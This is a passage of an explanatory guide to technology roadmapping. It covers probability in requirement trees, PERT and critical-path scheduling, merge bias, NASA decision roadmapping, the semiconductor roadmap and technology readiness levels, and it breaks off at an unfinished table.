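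### The arithmetic of a tree

Planners can't tell from either ranking how likely the whole plan is to succeed. To estimate that, they need a probability for each requirement and a way to combine them.

Suppose an end state has six necessary requirements. The planners estimate that five of them each have a 0.9 probability of being met and the sixth has a probability of 0.4. If the requirements succeed or fail independently, the probability of meeting all six is 0.9⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 0.24, even though five of them are each very likely to be met.

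The planners can afford one improvement. Making one of the strong requirements certain raises the plan's chance of success to 0.9⁴ × 0.4 = 0.26. Alternatively, they could fund a second, independent route to the weak requirement, also with a 0.4 probability of working. Both routes fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so at least one works with probability 0.64, and the plan's chance rises to 0.9⁵ × 0.64 = 0.38. The second route adds about 14 percentage points and the other improvement fewer than three, so the second route would be better value even at five times the price.

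It is only worth that much if the routes are independent. Suppose the weak requirement is a supply of oxygen made on the Moon. NASA's use cases include recovering oxygen directly from regolith, the loose soil and rock on the surface, and recovering water from regolith near the poles. Electricity can then split the water into hydrogen and oxygen. These two routes are not fully independent, because both need machines that can dig and carry regolith.

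Suppose such machines have a 0.5 probability of working, and each route has a 0.8 probability of working if they do. Each route on its own still has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, but the probability that at least one works falls from 0.64 to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.48. The second route therefore adds only 0.08 instead of 0.24, and the plan's chance is now 0.28.

The planners would do better to work on the digging machines. If they could make those certain to work, a single route would succeed with probability 0.8 and the plan with probability 0.47.

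| Plan | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 0.9⁵ × 0.4 | 0.24 |
| One strong requirement made certain | 0.9⁴ × 0.4 | 0.26 |
| Second route, with a shared cause of failure | 0.9⁵ × 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Second route, fully independent | 0.9⁵ × 0.64 | 0.38 |
| One route, shared cause removed | 0.9⁵ × 0.8 | 0.47 |

At an AND node, shared causes have the opposite effect. Suppose the five strong requirements can fail only together, because all of them depend on one rocket that has a 0.9 probability of working. The chance that all five succeed is then 0.9, not 0.9⁵ = 0.59, and the original plan's chance is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Assuming independence would make this plan look worse than it is, so planners cannot correct for shared causes by simply lowering every estimate.

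A tree can hide dependencies that its branches share. In NASA's decomposition, power and communications support almost every element, but NASA documents them once rather than under every objective. This keeps the tables readable, but someone who studies only the rover branch may not notice that it depends on the same power supply as the habitat branch. One remedy is to list each technology's dependencies, including suppliers, test sites and key staff, and then look for entries that recur.

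The probabilities are judgements, and the overall figure depends on how finely the planners split the tree. A planner who assigns 0.9 to every requirement will get 0.59 for a plan with five requirements and 0.35 for the same plan split into ten. The overall figure is therefore more useful for comparing ways to improve one tree than for predicting whether a programme will succeed.

### Looking for missing branches

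Leaving a requirement off the list has the same effect on the calculation as assuming it is certain to be met. If the planners in the example have overlooked a seventh requirement that has a 0.5 probability of being met, their real chance of success is 0.12, half of what they calculated.

A direct way to find omissions is to assume that every item on the list has succeeded, then try to explain how the end state could still fail. On the Moon, the reactor might work and the cables might arrive, but the habitat could still lack power because nobody was there to connect it. NASA's Moon Base targets include connecting and disconnecting cables remotely, but they appear under robotics rather than power, so a team that decomposed only the power branch could easily have missed them.

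Planners can also step through one complete mission chronologically, from preparations on Earth to the disposal of old equipment. They can use NASA's "reference missions", which group use cases into an example of how a mission might run. This helps them find the dull requirements at the beginning and end, which specialists in the main technology tend to forget.

Choosing a solution can add new branches to the tree. A reactor provides power in the dark, but NASA then needs facilities on Earth that can handle and launch large nuclear equipment. Revision C lists functions for this, far from the power functions. Planners should therefore do the search when the tree is new and repeat it after every major choice.

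It also helps to work from the bottom up, asking which requirement each current project serves. If a project serves none, either it is unnecessary or the tree is missing a requirement. People outside the programme can also help find gaps, particularly if they draw their own tree before seeing the official one. Some of the requirements they find may not be technologies, such as the willing consumers in the Dutch study of meat substitutes.

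### Splitting the hard part

A complete tree of requirements can still be of little help. Planners may divide the end state into twenty requirements, of which nineteen are routine and one is nearly as hard as the original problem. Teams finish the routine work first, so progress looks excellent for years.

A list of required functions can hide how much they differ in difficulty, because each item takes up about the same space. NASA's list of lunar functions gives one line to recovering cargo after it lands on Earth, which space agencies have done for decades. It also gives one line to "crew countermeasure system(s)", meaning exercise and other protection against the effects of spaceflight, for stays near the Moon that may last more than a year. Protecting the crew is harder on a Mars mission, because a crew that runs into trouble may need months to get home. Merancy and colleagues accept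 that missions near the Moon may not provide enough data to fully understand the risks of the round trip to Mars.

To check whether a split has divided up the difficulty, a planner can imagine that all but one of the requirements have been met and ask whether the remaining one is any easier than the original end state. If it is not, the split has achieved very little. Similarly, when the probability of meeting one requirement is close to that of the whole plan succeeding, nearly all the difficulty is still in that requirement.

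Another check is to ask a specialist what they would do first to meet the requirement, and what result would show progress. A specialist can't give a useful answer for "Keep the crew healthy on the way to Mars" until someone divides it into smaller requirements, such as limiting radiation exposure, limiting bone loss, and preparing the crew to handle medical emergencies alone. If the difficulty is in making the pieces work together, the tree needs a separate requirement for testing them as a whole.

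If planners cannot divide the hard part into pieces of hardware, they can try dividing it by what they do not know. In 2025, for example, NASA replaced a technology gap for identifying, characterising and mapping local resources on the Moon with five data gaps. One is the need for on-site measurements of the amount, distribution and physical form of ice near the surface.

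## Putting the work in order and on a calendar

A tree of requirements shows what a programme needs, but not when, or which tasks have to wait for others. Technology roadmaps usually show the timing on a chart, with time running from left to right and several layers stacked from top to bottom.

### The layered chart

Phaal and Muller, in *Towards visual strategy*, describe three broad layers in a roadmap. The top layer holds the reasons for acting, such as goals and market trends ("know-why"). The middle layer holds the products or systems that respond to those reasons ("know-what"). The bottom layer holds the technologies, skills, money and partners that the systems depend on ("know-how").

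Here is an invented chart for one part of Zealand's energy plan, the balancing of a grid that runs largely on wind:

| Layer | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | Electric cars and heat pumps raise demand | Old fossil-fuelled plants close | Wholly renewable supply |
| What | New gas plants that operators can convert later | Plants running on biomass gas | A grid that stays balanced all year |
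| How | A pilot biomass gas plant | Cheaper gas storage | Trained staff and spare parts for the whole fleet |

Planners can read the chart from top right to bottom left, asking what each goal requires, which roadmappers call "pull". They can also read it from bottom left to top right, asking what a new technology would make possible, which is called "push". Phaal and Muller suggest testing a chart by talking through one of these readings from end to end. If nobody can explain how the pilot plant leads to the 2050 goal, a step is missing or the pilot doesn't belong on the chart.

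They recommend five time bands: the past, the next year, the next three years, the next ten years, and a longer-term vision. In their view the one-year band is the most important output, because that is where the organisation commits money. Ten years is long enough for many companies, though they have seen charts covering two or three years for software and 100 years for energy. Based on their experience of running workshops, they also advise at most five to eight sub-layers in a layer and about 50 items on a page.

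### Two procedures for making one

T-Plan, which Robert Phaal and two Cambridge colleagues published in 2001, is a quick procedure for companies making their first roadmap. In the first of four workshops, staff from different departments rank what the market and the business need. In the second, they propose product features that would meet those needs, and in the third, technologies that would provide the features. In the fourth, they put the results on a chart with dates.

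Scoring tables that Phaal calls linkage grids connect the first three workshops. Suppose a drone maker's customers give range a weight of 5 and price a weight of 3. A bigger battery scores +3 for range and −2 for price, so its total is 5 × 3 − 3 × 2 = 9. A lighter airframe scores +2 for range and 0 for price, so its total is 10 and it ranks slightly higher. The team then scores technologies against the features in the same way.

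Garcia and Bray (1997), in *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, wrote a fuller guide for Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They divide the work into three phases. In the preliminary phase, the people who will pay for and use the roadmap agree on why they need it and what it will cover. For a whole industry this can easily take six months, partly because competing companies have to learn to work together. The second phase has seven steps, which they illustrate with an energy-efficient car:

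| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the product | An energy-efficient car |
| 2. Set the critical requirements, with targets | 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005 |
| 3. Name the main technology areas | Materials, engine controls, sensors |
| 4. Set targets for each area | How quickly the engine's computer has to work |
| 5. List alternatives, with timelines | Different materials, and when each could meet its target |
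| 6. Recommend which to pursue | The cheapest, the fastest or the best performer |
| 7. Write the report | The chart, the conditions that would sink the plan, and what it leaves out |

Step 4 turns a target for the car into a target for a research team. For the car to reach 80 miles per gallon, its controls may need to adjust the engine every few milliseconds, and that determines how fast the processor has to be. Linking the two targets also helps avoid wasted effort, because doubling the processor's speed again may do nothing for fuel economy if the car's weight is now the obstacle.

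In the third phase, a larger group criticises the draft, the organisations write project plans, and someone reviews the roadmap regularly. Garcia and Bray include this phase because usually only a few people write the draft, but many others have to act on it.

Both procedures start from needs, but neither requires people to begin at the end of the timeline. *On 'self-facilitating' templates for technology and innovation strategy workshops* (Phaal, Kerr and colleagues, 2016) describes a newer workshop template that does. Participants first describe the future they want, on the right of a wall chart, and then the present, on the left. They connect the two with stepping stones and decision points, add what each step needs, and draw alternative routes. Finally, they write down their assumptions and what they don't know.

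Phaal and colleagues compared this template with an older one at a Swedish engineering company. Six groups of three or four people worked for an hour on three business opportunities. Two groups worked on each opportunity, one with the new template and one with the old. Participants rated the new template higher for completeness, consistency, quality and ease of use. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the test was small, the researchers had designed the template themselves, and the ratings didn't measure whether the plans worked.

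### Dependencies and the critical path

A layered chart shows roughly when things happen, but it becomes unreadable if it includes every task. For detailed scheduling, planners use a dependency network, a diagram with an arrow from each task to the tasks that cannot start until it is finished. This invented example is for a reactor on the Moon:

| Task | Has to wait for | Expected years |
|---|---|---|
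| A. Develop the reactor | Nothing | 5 |
| B. Build a test facility | Nothing | 3 |
| C. Test the reactor | A and B | 2 |
| D. Develop the power cables | Nothing | 4 |
| E. Connect and test everything | C and D | 1 |

Reactor tests cannot start until year 5, so the final task cannot start until year 7, and the project finishes in year 8 at the earliest. The longest chain, A–C–E, is the critical path. The test facility could finish two years late, and the cables three years late, without delaying the project. Schedulers call this slack "float".

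Spending money to speed up the cables would therefore not bring the finish forward. Cutting the reactor programme from five years to two would bring it forward by only two years, from year 8 to year 6, because everyone would then be waiting for the test facility. Planners have to recalculate the critical path whenever an estimate changes.

Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed the critical path method in 1957. Their 1959 paper, *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*, presented it as a way to coordinate the many trades and suppliers in a large engineering project. The US Navy developed a very similar method at almost the same time. *Project network models past, present, and future*, published by PMI, a professional body for project managers, traces both methods to older tools such as bar charts.

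### PERT

The Navy's version was for Polaris, a nuclear missile that submarines could launch from underwater. Work on the method began on 27 January 1958, according to the Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958). It was soon renamed PERT, for Program Evaluation and Review Technique. *Application of a Technique for Research and Development Program Evaluation* (1959) explains that managers wanted to know how far the programme had got, whether its schedule was realistic, and how a proposed change would affect it.

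DuPont's engineers could estimate the length of a construction task from experience, but much of the work on Polaris was new. PERT therefore asks for three estimates of each task: optimistic, most likely and pessimistic. Suppose the people developing the lunar reactor give 2, 4 and 12 years. PERT counts the most likely figure four times:

Expected time = (2 + 4 × 4 + 12) ÷ 6 = 5.0 years

Standard deviation = (12 − 2) ÷ 6 = 1.7 years

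The standard deviation measures how widely the time might vary. The expected time is a year longer than the most likely one because the task could overrun by eight years but finish at most two years early. A planner who scheduled every task at its most likely length would be too optimistic about nearly all of them.

PERT then adds the expected times along the critical path, which gives 8 years here. The combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the tasks' squared standard deviations. If testing the reactor has a standard deviation of 0.5 years and the final task 0.3, the combined figure is √(1.7² + 0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.8 years. If the total time follows a normal distribution, the chance of finishing within 10 years is about 87%.

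This figure is less reliable than it looks. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* examines errors from the shape of curve that PERT assumes for each task and from its formula for the standard deviation. A simpler problem is that the three estimates are guesses. If the reactor's pessimistic estimate should have been 20 years, the later arithmetic will not correct it.

It is also unclear how much PERT helped Polaris. Vice Admiral William Raborn, who ran the programme, credited PERT with saving a year, according to PMI's *They wrote the book*, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The political scientist Harvey Sapolsky argued in his 1972 history of Polaris that PERT did more to convince outsiders that the programme was well managed than to help run it.

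### Why joining strands slip

PERT has a more serious flaw when several strands of work must all finish before the project can proceed. Suppose three independent strands each have an 80% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all three are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Each team can truthfully report that it will probably be on time, while the project has only about an even chance. For the project to have an 80% chance, each team would need about a 93% chance of being ready on time.

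The expected date also moves later. If three independent tasks like the reactor run in parallel, each with an expected time of 5.0 years and a standard deviation of 1.7, the last will finish after about 6.4 years on average, assuming the times follow a normal curve. A standard PERT calculation would still give 5.0 years because it follows only one path.

Schedulers call this merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, a page of guidance from the US government's audit office, explains that the latest strand determines when the work can continue, and that any strand may turn out to be the latest. Finishing one strand early doesn't make up for finishing another late. PMI's *Project schedule risk analysis* advises against using PERT to judge the risk of any schedule with parallel paths, which nearly all real schedules have.

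The error can be large. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which PERT would have led the manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. The error is largest when several paths have similar expected lengths and large uncertainties, which is common in research.

Planners can estimate the effect by simulation. A computer picks a random duration for every task, calculates the finishing date, and repeats this thousands of times. It can also count how often each task was on the critical path, which shows the risk in a task that has some float but a very uncertain duration. If the strands share a cause of delay, such as reliance on one laboratory, the simulation has to include it.

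To reduce merge bias, planners can leave spare time before each join, start the uncertain strands earlier, or redesign the work so that fewer strands have to meet. Spare time at the end of each task is less useful because people tend to use it whether or not they need it.

### Which decisions to take first

Some work depends on a decision rather than on another task. NASA therefore maps its decisions for Mars much as a scheduler maps tasks, and calls this decision roadmapping. Its staff reviewed decades of earlier Mars studies to find the choices that had shaped them, and also worked down from the agency's current objectives. They identified nearly 100 candidate key decisions.

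They then modelled which decisions affect which others, and picked seven to study first:

- which scientific questions have priority
- what the first series of missions should achieve
- how many missions there should be, and how often
- how much risk of losing a crew is acceptable
- how many people should land on Mars
- how many should travel to its vicinity
- which technology should generate power on the surface

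All seven decisions constrain many later choices. The colour of the handrails may also affect several vehicles, but engineers can choose it later without changing much else. The order of the seven decisions matters because NASA expects new human spaceflight systems to take 5 to 15 years to develop, so reversing a decision is slow and expensive.

For example, if NASA decided how many people would travel to Mars before deciding how many would land, the first decision would cap the second. It makes more sense to work out how many people the surface mission needs and then design the ship. Past studies often chose the vehicles first and then fitted the crew to them, according to NASA's *Moon to Mars Architecture Executive Overview* (2024).

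In 2025 NASA settled on a crew of at least four for the surface of Mars, and it is considering up to six. Astronauts never do spacewalks alone, and the crew needs its own specialists because a radio message can take 22 minutes to reach Earth. But each additional person requires more supplies and a bigger lander.

The order of decisions depends on when opportunities close as well as on how many later choices each decision affects. NASA holds that scientific priorities should come early because they affect most other decisions, but it settled power first of the seven, in 2024. It was already planning power systems for the Moon, and the opportunity to design those with Mars in mind was closing. NASA also kept this commitment narrow by choosing fission without allocating any money or ruling out other sources as backups.

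### When to run routes in parallel, and when to wait

Garcia and Bray advise pursuing several routes at once when uncertainty is high, with decision points for dropping the less promising ones. Whether the parallel work is worth the money depends largely on what a delay would cost.

Suppose two independent routes to a technology each take four years, cost $100 million, and have a 50% chance of working. If the planners try them one after the other, they have a 50% chance of success by year 4 and a 75% chance by year 8. They spend $150 million on average, because half the time they don't need the second route. If they run both from the start, they spend $200 million and have a 75% chance of success by year 4. Running both therefore costs $50 million more on average and gives a 25% chance of saving four years.

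Funding both routes may be worth the money on the critical path and wasteful elsewhere. The planners can spend less if an early test would show which route is better. If they spread the spending evenly over the four years and drop the weaker route after the first, the total is $125 million. They should agree on the test before they start, because a year later each route will have a team that wants to continue.

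Waiting is cheaper still, and it makes sense if planners expect useful information and no other work depends on the choice. To find out how long they can wait, they work back from the date they need the result. Suppose they need the lunar reactor by 2040. The critical path is expected to take 8 years, so if they commit in 2032, they have only about an even chance of being on time. If they commit in 2030, the chance is about 87% on the PERT estimate. Even 2030 may be too late, because the estimate doesn't account for merge bias.

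### Checking a target against the trend

A schedule also has to be technically feasible. Someone can write "twice the range by 2032" on a chart without knowing whether the technology can improve that quickly. To check this, Olivier de Weck, an MIT engineer who once ran technology planning at Airbus, asks four questions in his 2022 textbook *Technology Roadmapping and Development*: where is the technology today, where could it go, where should it go, and where will the organisation take it?

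De Weck's method relies on figures of merit, numbers that measure how well a technology performs. One of his examples is a pilotless, high-altitude solar-electric aircraft that could do some of the work of a satellite. Its main figure of merit is endurance, the number of days it can stay in the air. The imaginary company in his example wants an aircraft that can carry 10 kilograms for 500 days and enter service in 2030.

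The record of real aircraft gives an idea of how ambitious that is. Zephyr, a solar aircraft first developed in Britain, stayed up for 14 days in 2010 and 67 days in 2025. If endurance kept growing at that rate, about 11% a year, the record would be about 113 days in 2030. Reaching 500 days by then would take growth of about 50% a year. Two flights are weak evidence of a trend, and endurance may jump when a single part improves, but a planner who keeps the target should be able to explain what will make endurance grow faster.

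The next step is to model how endurance depends on the parts of the aircraft. During the day, the solar cells have to collect enough energy to keep it flying and to charge the batteries for the night. The batteries charge and discharge once a day, so a 500-day flight needs batteries that last about 500 cycles. De Weck's roadmap therefore includes two projects due by 2027: a demonstration aircraft that can fly for a year near the equator, and a lithium-sulphur battery that survives 500 cycles.

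Physical limits show where a trend has to end. A solar cell with a single light-absorbing layer can convert at most about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity. If such a cell is 24% efficient today and improves by a relative 3% a year, it reaches that limit in about 11 years. A roadmap that extends the trend for 20 years is impossible unless it includes a change of design, such as a cell with several layers. Physical limits also show which parts still have room to improve.

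De Weck's approach works best when people agree on what to measure and have a record of past performance. It is much less useful when a technology is too new to have a trend, or when nobody knows how to measure its most important property.

### The semiconductor roadmap

The best-known technology roadmap covers the manufacture of computer chips. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association brought companies, universities and government laboratories together to write it. The companies competed on chip design but shared an interest in the machines and materials for making chips. Garcia explains in *Introduction to technology roadmapping* that the process gave them shared performance targets and a common path for research. By 1999 the roadmap had become the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), with partners in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

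The first edition centred on feature size, the width of the smallest structures on a chip. Garcia and Bray report that it projected a fall from 0.5 microns in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007, in three-year steps. Five equal steps would each cut the width by about 28%, which roughly halves the area of each component. Teams for 11 technical areas then worked out what they had to achieve for each step.

Later editions used colours to show how close manufacturers were to meeting each target. White meant that manufacturers already had a solution, yellow that they knew of one, and red that nobody knew how to manufacture what the target required. Engineers called a solid block of red cells the "red brick wall". From each red cell, researchers could see what was missing and when the industry would need it.

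Suppliers used the targets to coordinate investments that none could sensibly have made alone. A machine that prints finer patterns is useless without light-sensitive coatings and inspection equipment of the same precision, and each comes from a different company. With a shared date, each supplier could invest expecting the others to be ready. Sematech, the industry's research consortium, used the roadmap to choose between projects.

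The roadmap left the method open, which turned out to be important. The early version listed X-rays, electron beams and ion beams as options for printing patterns, but none became the standard way to mass-produce chips. Manufacturers kept improving optical printing for much longer than many had expected, and began using extreme ultraviolet light in volume only around 2019.

People still disagree about whether the roadmap caused progress or merely predicted it. Phaal writes that it accelerated innovation, citing a 2004 doctoral thesis by Robert Schaller. But chips had been improving at a similar pace long before 1992. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, described the trend in 1965, and smaller components were profitable with or without a roadmap.

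The first edition's forecast was too slow. Intel was selling chips from its 90-nanometre (0.09-micron) generation in early 2004, about three years ahead of the projected date for 0.1 microns, though generation names are only a rough guide to size. This suggests that companies were not simply following the schedule. They may have tried to beat it because their competitors had read it too, in which case the roadmap did affect the pace. Companies' progress also influenced the roadmap, since later editions moved their dates to match it. Most plausibly, the roadmap didn't create the trend but helped suppliers keep up with it. Nobody can measure how much it helped, because there was no comparable chip industry without a roadmap.

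The semiconductor roadmap changed form when the industry's needs could no longer be summed up as smaller components. From the mid-2000s, heat prevented manufacturers from making chips much faster just by shrinking their components. Phones needed low power and built-in sensors, while data centres needed fast connections between chips. The cost of new factories had also left only a handful of companies making the most advanced chips, so fewer companies needed a shared schedule.

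The last ITRS appeared in 2016, and the engineering society IEEE replaced it with the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). According to IEEE's *Roadmaps (technology Planning)*, the IRDS, like the ITRS, sets out the industry's shared view of the problems it has to solve over 10 to 15 years. The ITRS was mostly based on the assumption that if chips kept shrinking, people would find uses for them. The IRDS gives more weight to the uses, such as phones and data centres, and works back to the chips they require.

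## Measuring technical maturity and tracking progress

Once planners have scheduled the work, they need to find out whether each technology will be ready in time. Asking its developers may not be enough, because different teams may use "working prototype" for anything from wires on a bench to hardware that has already flown. NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1980s to compare the maturity of very different technologies. The scale usually runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a system has worked successfully in operation.

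### The scale, level by level

The table applies the scale to a hypothetical lithium-sulphur battery that must keep a solar aircraft flying overnight in the stratosphere. The levels follow the *TRA Guide*, the US Government Accountability Office's 2020 manual on technology readiness assessments.

| TRL | Meaning | Evidence for the battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Published experiments in which lithium and sulphur repeatedly store and release charge |
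| 2 | Application formulated | A paper that proposes the battery for solar aircraft and calculates the energy needed for one night |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Laboratory measurements of single cells, compared with predictions |
| 4 | Components work in a laboratory | Bench tests of a rough battery pack, with an estimate of how it differs from the final one |
| 5 | Components work in a relevant environment | Tests of the rough pack, connected to a charger and motor, in a cold, low-pressure chamber |
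| 6 | Prototype works in a relevant environment | Chamber tests of a pack close to the final weight, size and performance |
| 7 | Prototype works in the operational environment | A flight in the stratosphere with the prototype pack |
| 8 | Final system passes its tests | Tests of the finished battery in the full range of conditions it will meet |
| 9 | System proven in operation | Records of successful missions |

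A relevant environment reproduces the conditions most likely to make the technology fail, here cold and thin air. The operational environment is where the technology will actually be used. Going from TRL 5 to TRL 6 therefore requires a more realistic battery, and going from TRL 6 to TRL 7 requires testing it in a more realistic place.

At the middle levels, the developers need both a successful test and a record of who ran it, how the conditions differed from real ones, how the results compared with expectations, and which problems remain.

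A TRL can also go down. If the company decides to fly its aircraft in colder air than it first planned, the earlier chamber tests no longer show that the battery works in a relevant environment.

Organisations also define the levels differently. At the US Department of Defense, TRL 7 requires a prototype that works in its operational environment. The Department of Energy requires only a relevant environment at that level, so a full-scale plant for treating nuclear waste can reach TRL 7 by processing substitutes for the waste. NASA (2023) acknowledged that people could interpret its definitions differently, and it issued new guidance in 2020 and 2021. Anyone comparing two TRLs should ask for the definitions and test reports behind them.

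### How an independent assessment works

GAO divides a readiness assessment into five steps:

1. The programme manager writes a plan and recruits a team, usually three to five experts from outside the programme. They may come from other laboratories or universities, or be retired staff.
2. The manager and the team identify the critical technologies. A technology is critical if it is new, or used in a new way, and the system can't meet its requirements on time and within budget without it.
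3. The team agrees with the manager on what evidence each level requires, checks the test reports, interviews the people who ran the tests, and rates each technology. If the evidence is too weak, the team can ask for more or decline to give a rating.
4. The team writes a report. Managers check its facts and respond in writing, and the report includes any disagreements along with the evidence on both sides.
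5. Decision-makers use the report. If a technology is immature, they can switch to an alternative, discuss easier requirements with the users, or pay for more development.

Mistakes in step 2 are especially damaging because nobody rates a technology that isn't on the list. When the US Navy assessed its Columbia-class submarines in 2015, it did not identify several technologies as critical, and GAO concluded that the Navy had understated the technical risk. The US Army also failed to identify all the critical technologies in its Crusader artillery system, partly because it had worked with some of them for so long.

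Independent assessment matters because the people closest to a programme have reasons to be optimistic. A contractor may overrate a technology to win a contract, and a manager may accept an immature one because its promised performance attracts funding. Assessments also go out of date. Experts told GAO that an assessment remains valid for one to six months, depending on how quickly the technology changes.

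Teams can find problems early by rating their own work between formal reviews. These ratings don't need the full procedure, but nobody should treat them as independent evidence.

### NASA's rule

Under NASA policy, critical technologies should reach TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, which comes near the end of the planning stage, before NASA commits to a cost and a launch date and starts building. NASA makes its final assessment of maturity just before this review. The systems engineering requirements behind the policy apply directly to NASA centres, but to contractors only as far as their contracts specify.

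GAO prefers technologies to reach TRL 7 before a programme starts developing a product, but it accepts TRL 6 for spacecraft because testing every technology in space first would be impractical.

Most NASA projects report that they follow the rule. Of the 11 projects with critical technologies to report in GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024), nine had brought them to TRL 6 in time. The projects rated their own technologies, so this is weaker evidence than independent assessments would be.

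The other two were the Roman space telescope and the Power and Propulsion Element for Gateway, the station once planned for lunar orbit. The last of Roman's nine technologies reached TRL 6 more than two years after the review. None of the Power and Propulsion Element's nine technologies had reached TRL 6 when NASA reviewed its design in November 2021, and two still had not by January 2024.

### Does low maturity predict delay?

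Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007; journal version 2008), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, tested this with data on 28 NASA programmes. They compared NASA's first estimate of each programme's duration with how long it actually took. For example, a programme planned to take five years that took eight slipped by 60%. They then grouped the programmes by average TRL at the start and fitted curves to the average and the worst slippage.

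| TRL at start | Average slippage | Worst case on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | about 210% |
| 5 | 57% | about 120% |
| 6 | 20% | about 67% |
| 7 | 19% | about 38% |
| 8 | 7% | about 21% |

Programmes with more mature technology slipped less on average, and their slippage was easier to predict. Average slippage fell most between TRL 5 and TRL 6, which fits NASA's choice of threshold, but this could be chance, because there were only about six programmes at each level. At every level, including TRL 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule.

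The fitted curve for average slippage has an R² of 0.94, which measures how closely the curve follows the five averages. It doesn't show how accurately the curve would predict the delay of a single programme.

Dubos and colleagues also used their model to work out how much spare time a schedule needs. For a programme at TRL 6, they recommend adding at least 30% to the initial estimate. A 30% margin leaves a 50% chance of overrunning, and a 43% margin lowers that to 20%.

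These margins may be too small. Dubos and colleagues assumed that slippage follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation equal to a quarter of the range between the best and worst cases. Dividing by four is reasonable for a sample of about 30, but in a sample of six the range is typically only about 2.5 standard deviations. Dividing by 2.5 instead would raise the 43% margin to about 51%. *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change* (Conrow, 2011), a comment on their work, examines the probability distributions among other points.

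### Does it predict higher costs?

GAO's *Best Practices*, a 1999 report, applied TRLs to 23 technologies in military and commercial products and compared the ratings with what happened later. GAO's guide gives the figures for four of the products:

| Product | TRLs at start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche military helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
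| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

These products differed in more than maturity. Comanche's cost also grew because officials changed the programme's scope, funding and pace. Both troubled products were weapons, and both successful ones were commercial. GAO also lists five immature technologies for each weapon but one or two technologies for each commercial product.

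The NASA data have a similar weakness. Programmes that begin with immature technology are often also more ambitious in other ways, and Dubos and colleagues name complexity and changing requirements as other likely causes of delay. If those factors cause the delays, raising the TRL of one component will not prevent them.

Neither comparison shows that developing a technology before the programme starts would deliver the finished system sooner. Suppose NASA estimates that a spacecraft will take five years. If the programme starts at TRL 4 and slips by the average 78%, it takes 8.9 years. If NASA first spends three years raising the technology to TRL 7, and the programme then slips by the average 19%, the spacecraft still takes about 9 years in total.

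Waiting may still be the better choice, because a small research team is easier to close if the technology fails and costs much less than a full programme held up by one part. The evidence supports treating a low TRL as a warning that the schedule and budget are unreliable, but not using these percentages to predict how much time or money more development would save.

### What TRLs leave out

A TRL describes what a technology has already done, not how hard the next step will be. Suppose two batteries are both at TRL 5, but one needs a better seal and the other needs an electrolyte that nobody has discovered. Only the first is likely to be ready next year.

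NASA's technology assessments use technology readiness levels (TRLs) to establish a technology's current maturity, then the Advancement Degree of Difficulty (AD2) to work out what it would take to advance. For AD2, assessors answer questions about design, manufacturing, software, testing and operations to estimate the work needed to reach the next level, its cost, how long it will take and how likely it is to fail. These estimates are useful for setting dates, but they are less certain than a TRL because they concern work that nobody has done yet.

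TRLs also give little information about whether components work together. Engineers have proposed integration readiness levels (IRLs), which rate the connection between two components, and system readiness levels (SRLs), which combine the ratings for a whole system. Popovich (2026), a systems engineer at Northrop Grumman, has asked whether IRLs and SRLs convey the maturity of a complex system better than TRLs do.

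One common formula for SRLs divides every rating by 9, so that the highest is 1. Suppose a battery and a motor are both at TRL 9, but engineers have barely tested the connection between them and give it an IRL of 3. The battery's score is the average of its own maturity, 1, and the motor's maturity multiplied by the connection's rating, 1 × 3/9:

(1 + 0.33) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.67

The low score draws attention to a problem that two TRLs of 9 would hide. But the arithmetic is questionable because it treats level 9 as three times as good as level 3, when the levels only rank stages of development.

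Manufacturing readiness levels address another omission by measuring whether a factory can produce the technology reliably and at an acceptable cost. They matter much more for a battery that a company plans to sell by the thousand than for a single spacecraft.

### Why average TRLs mislead

Averaging TRLs has the same mathematical problem, and it can also hide the one component that is holding up the whole system. Suppose the solar aircraft has four main parts:

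| Part | TRL this year | TRL next year |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe | 7 | 9 |
| Solar cells | 7 | 9 |
| Motors | 7 | 9 |
| Battery | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 6 | 7.5 |

The average TRL is already 6, although the battery, at TRL 3, has barely worked in a laboratory. Over the next year the average rises to 7.5, but the aircraft is no closer to flying through the night because the battery is still at TRL 3. GAO advises rating a group of technologies by its lowest TRL, which would be 3 throughout the year.

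Dubos and colleagues averaged the TRLs of a programme's components, weighting each by its share of the programme's cost, and then rounded down. They reasoned that a component with a small share of the cost is either unimportant or already mature, so it is unlikely to delay the programme. But a cheap component can be essential. If the battery is at TRL 3 and accounts for 10% of the cost, and everything else is at TRL 8, the weighted average is 7.5, which rounds down to 7. Based on their data, the expected delay would then be about 19%, even if the battery is on the critical path and needs another decade of research.

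In later work, Dubos and Saleh treated a spacecraft as a portfolio of technologies and studied how the number of instruments, the maturity of each, and the mix of maturity levels affect delivery.

The lowest TRL is a safer summary than the average, but it can be the same whether a system has one immature component or ten. A better summary lists the TRL of every technology, starting with the least mature.

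### How to write a milestone and a decision point

A milestone needs a result, a threshold, a judge and a date. To turn it into a decision point, planners add the consequence of a miss. Here is an invented example for the battery:

| Part | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
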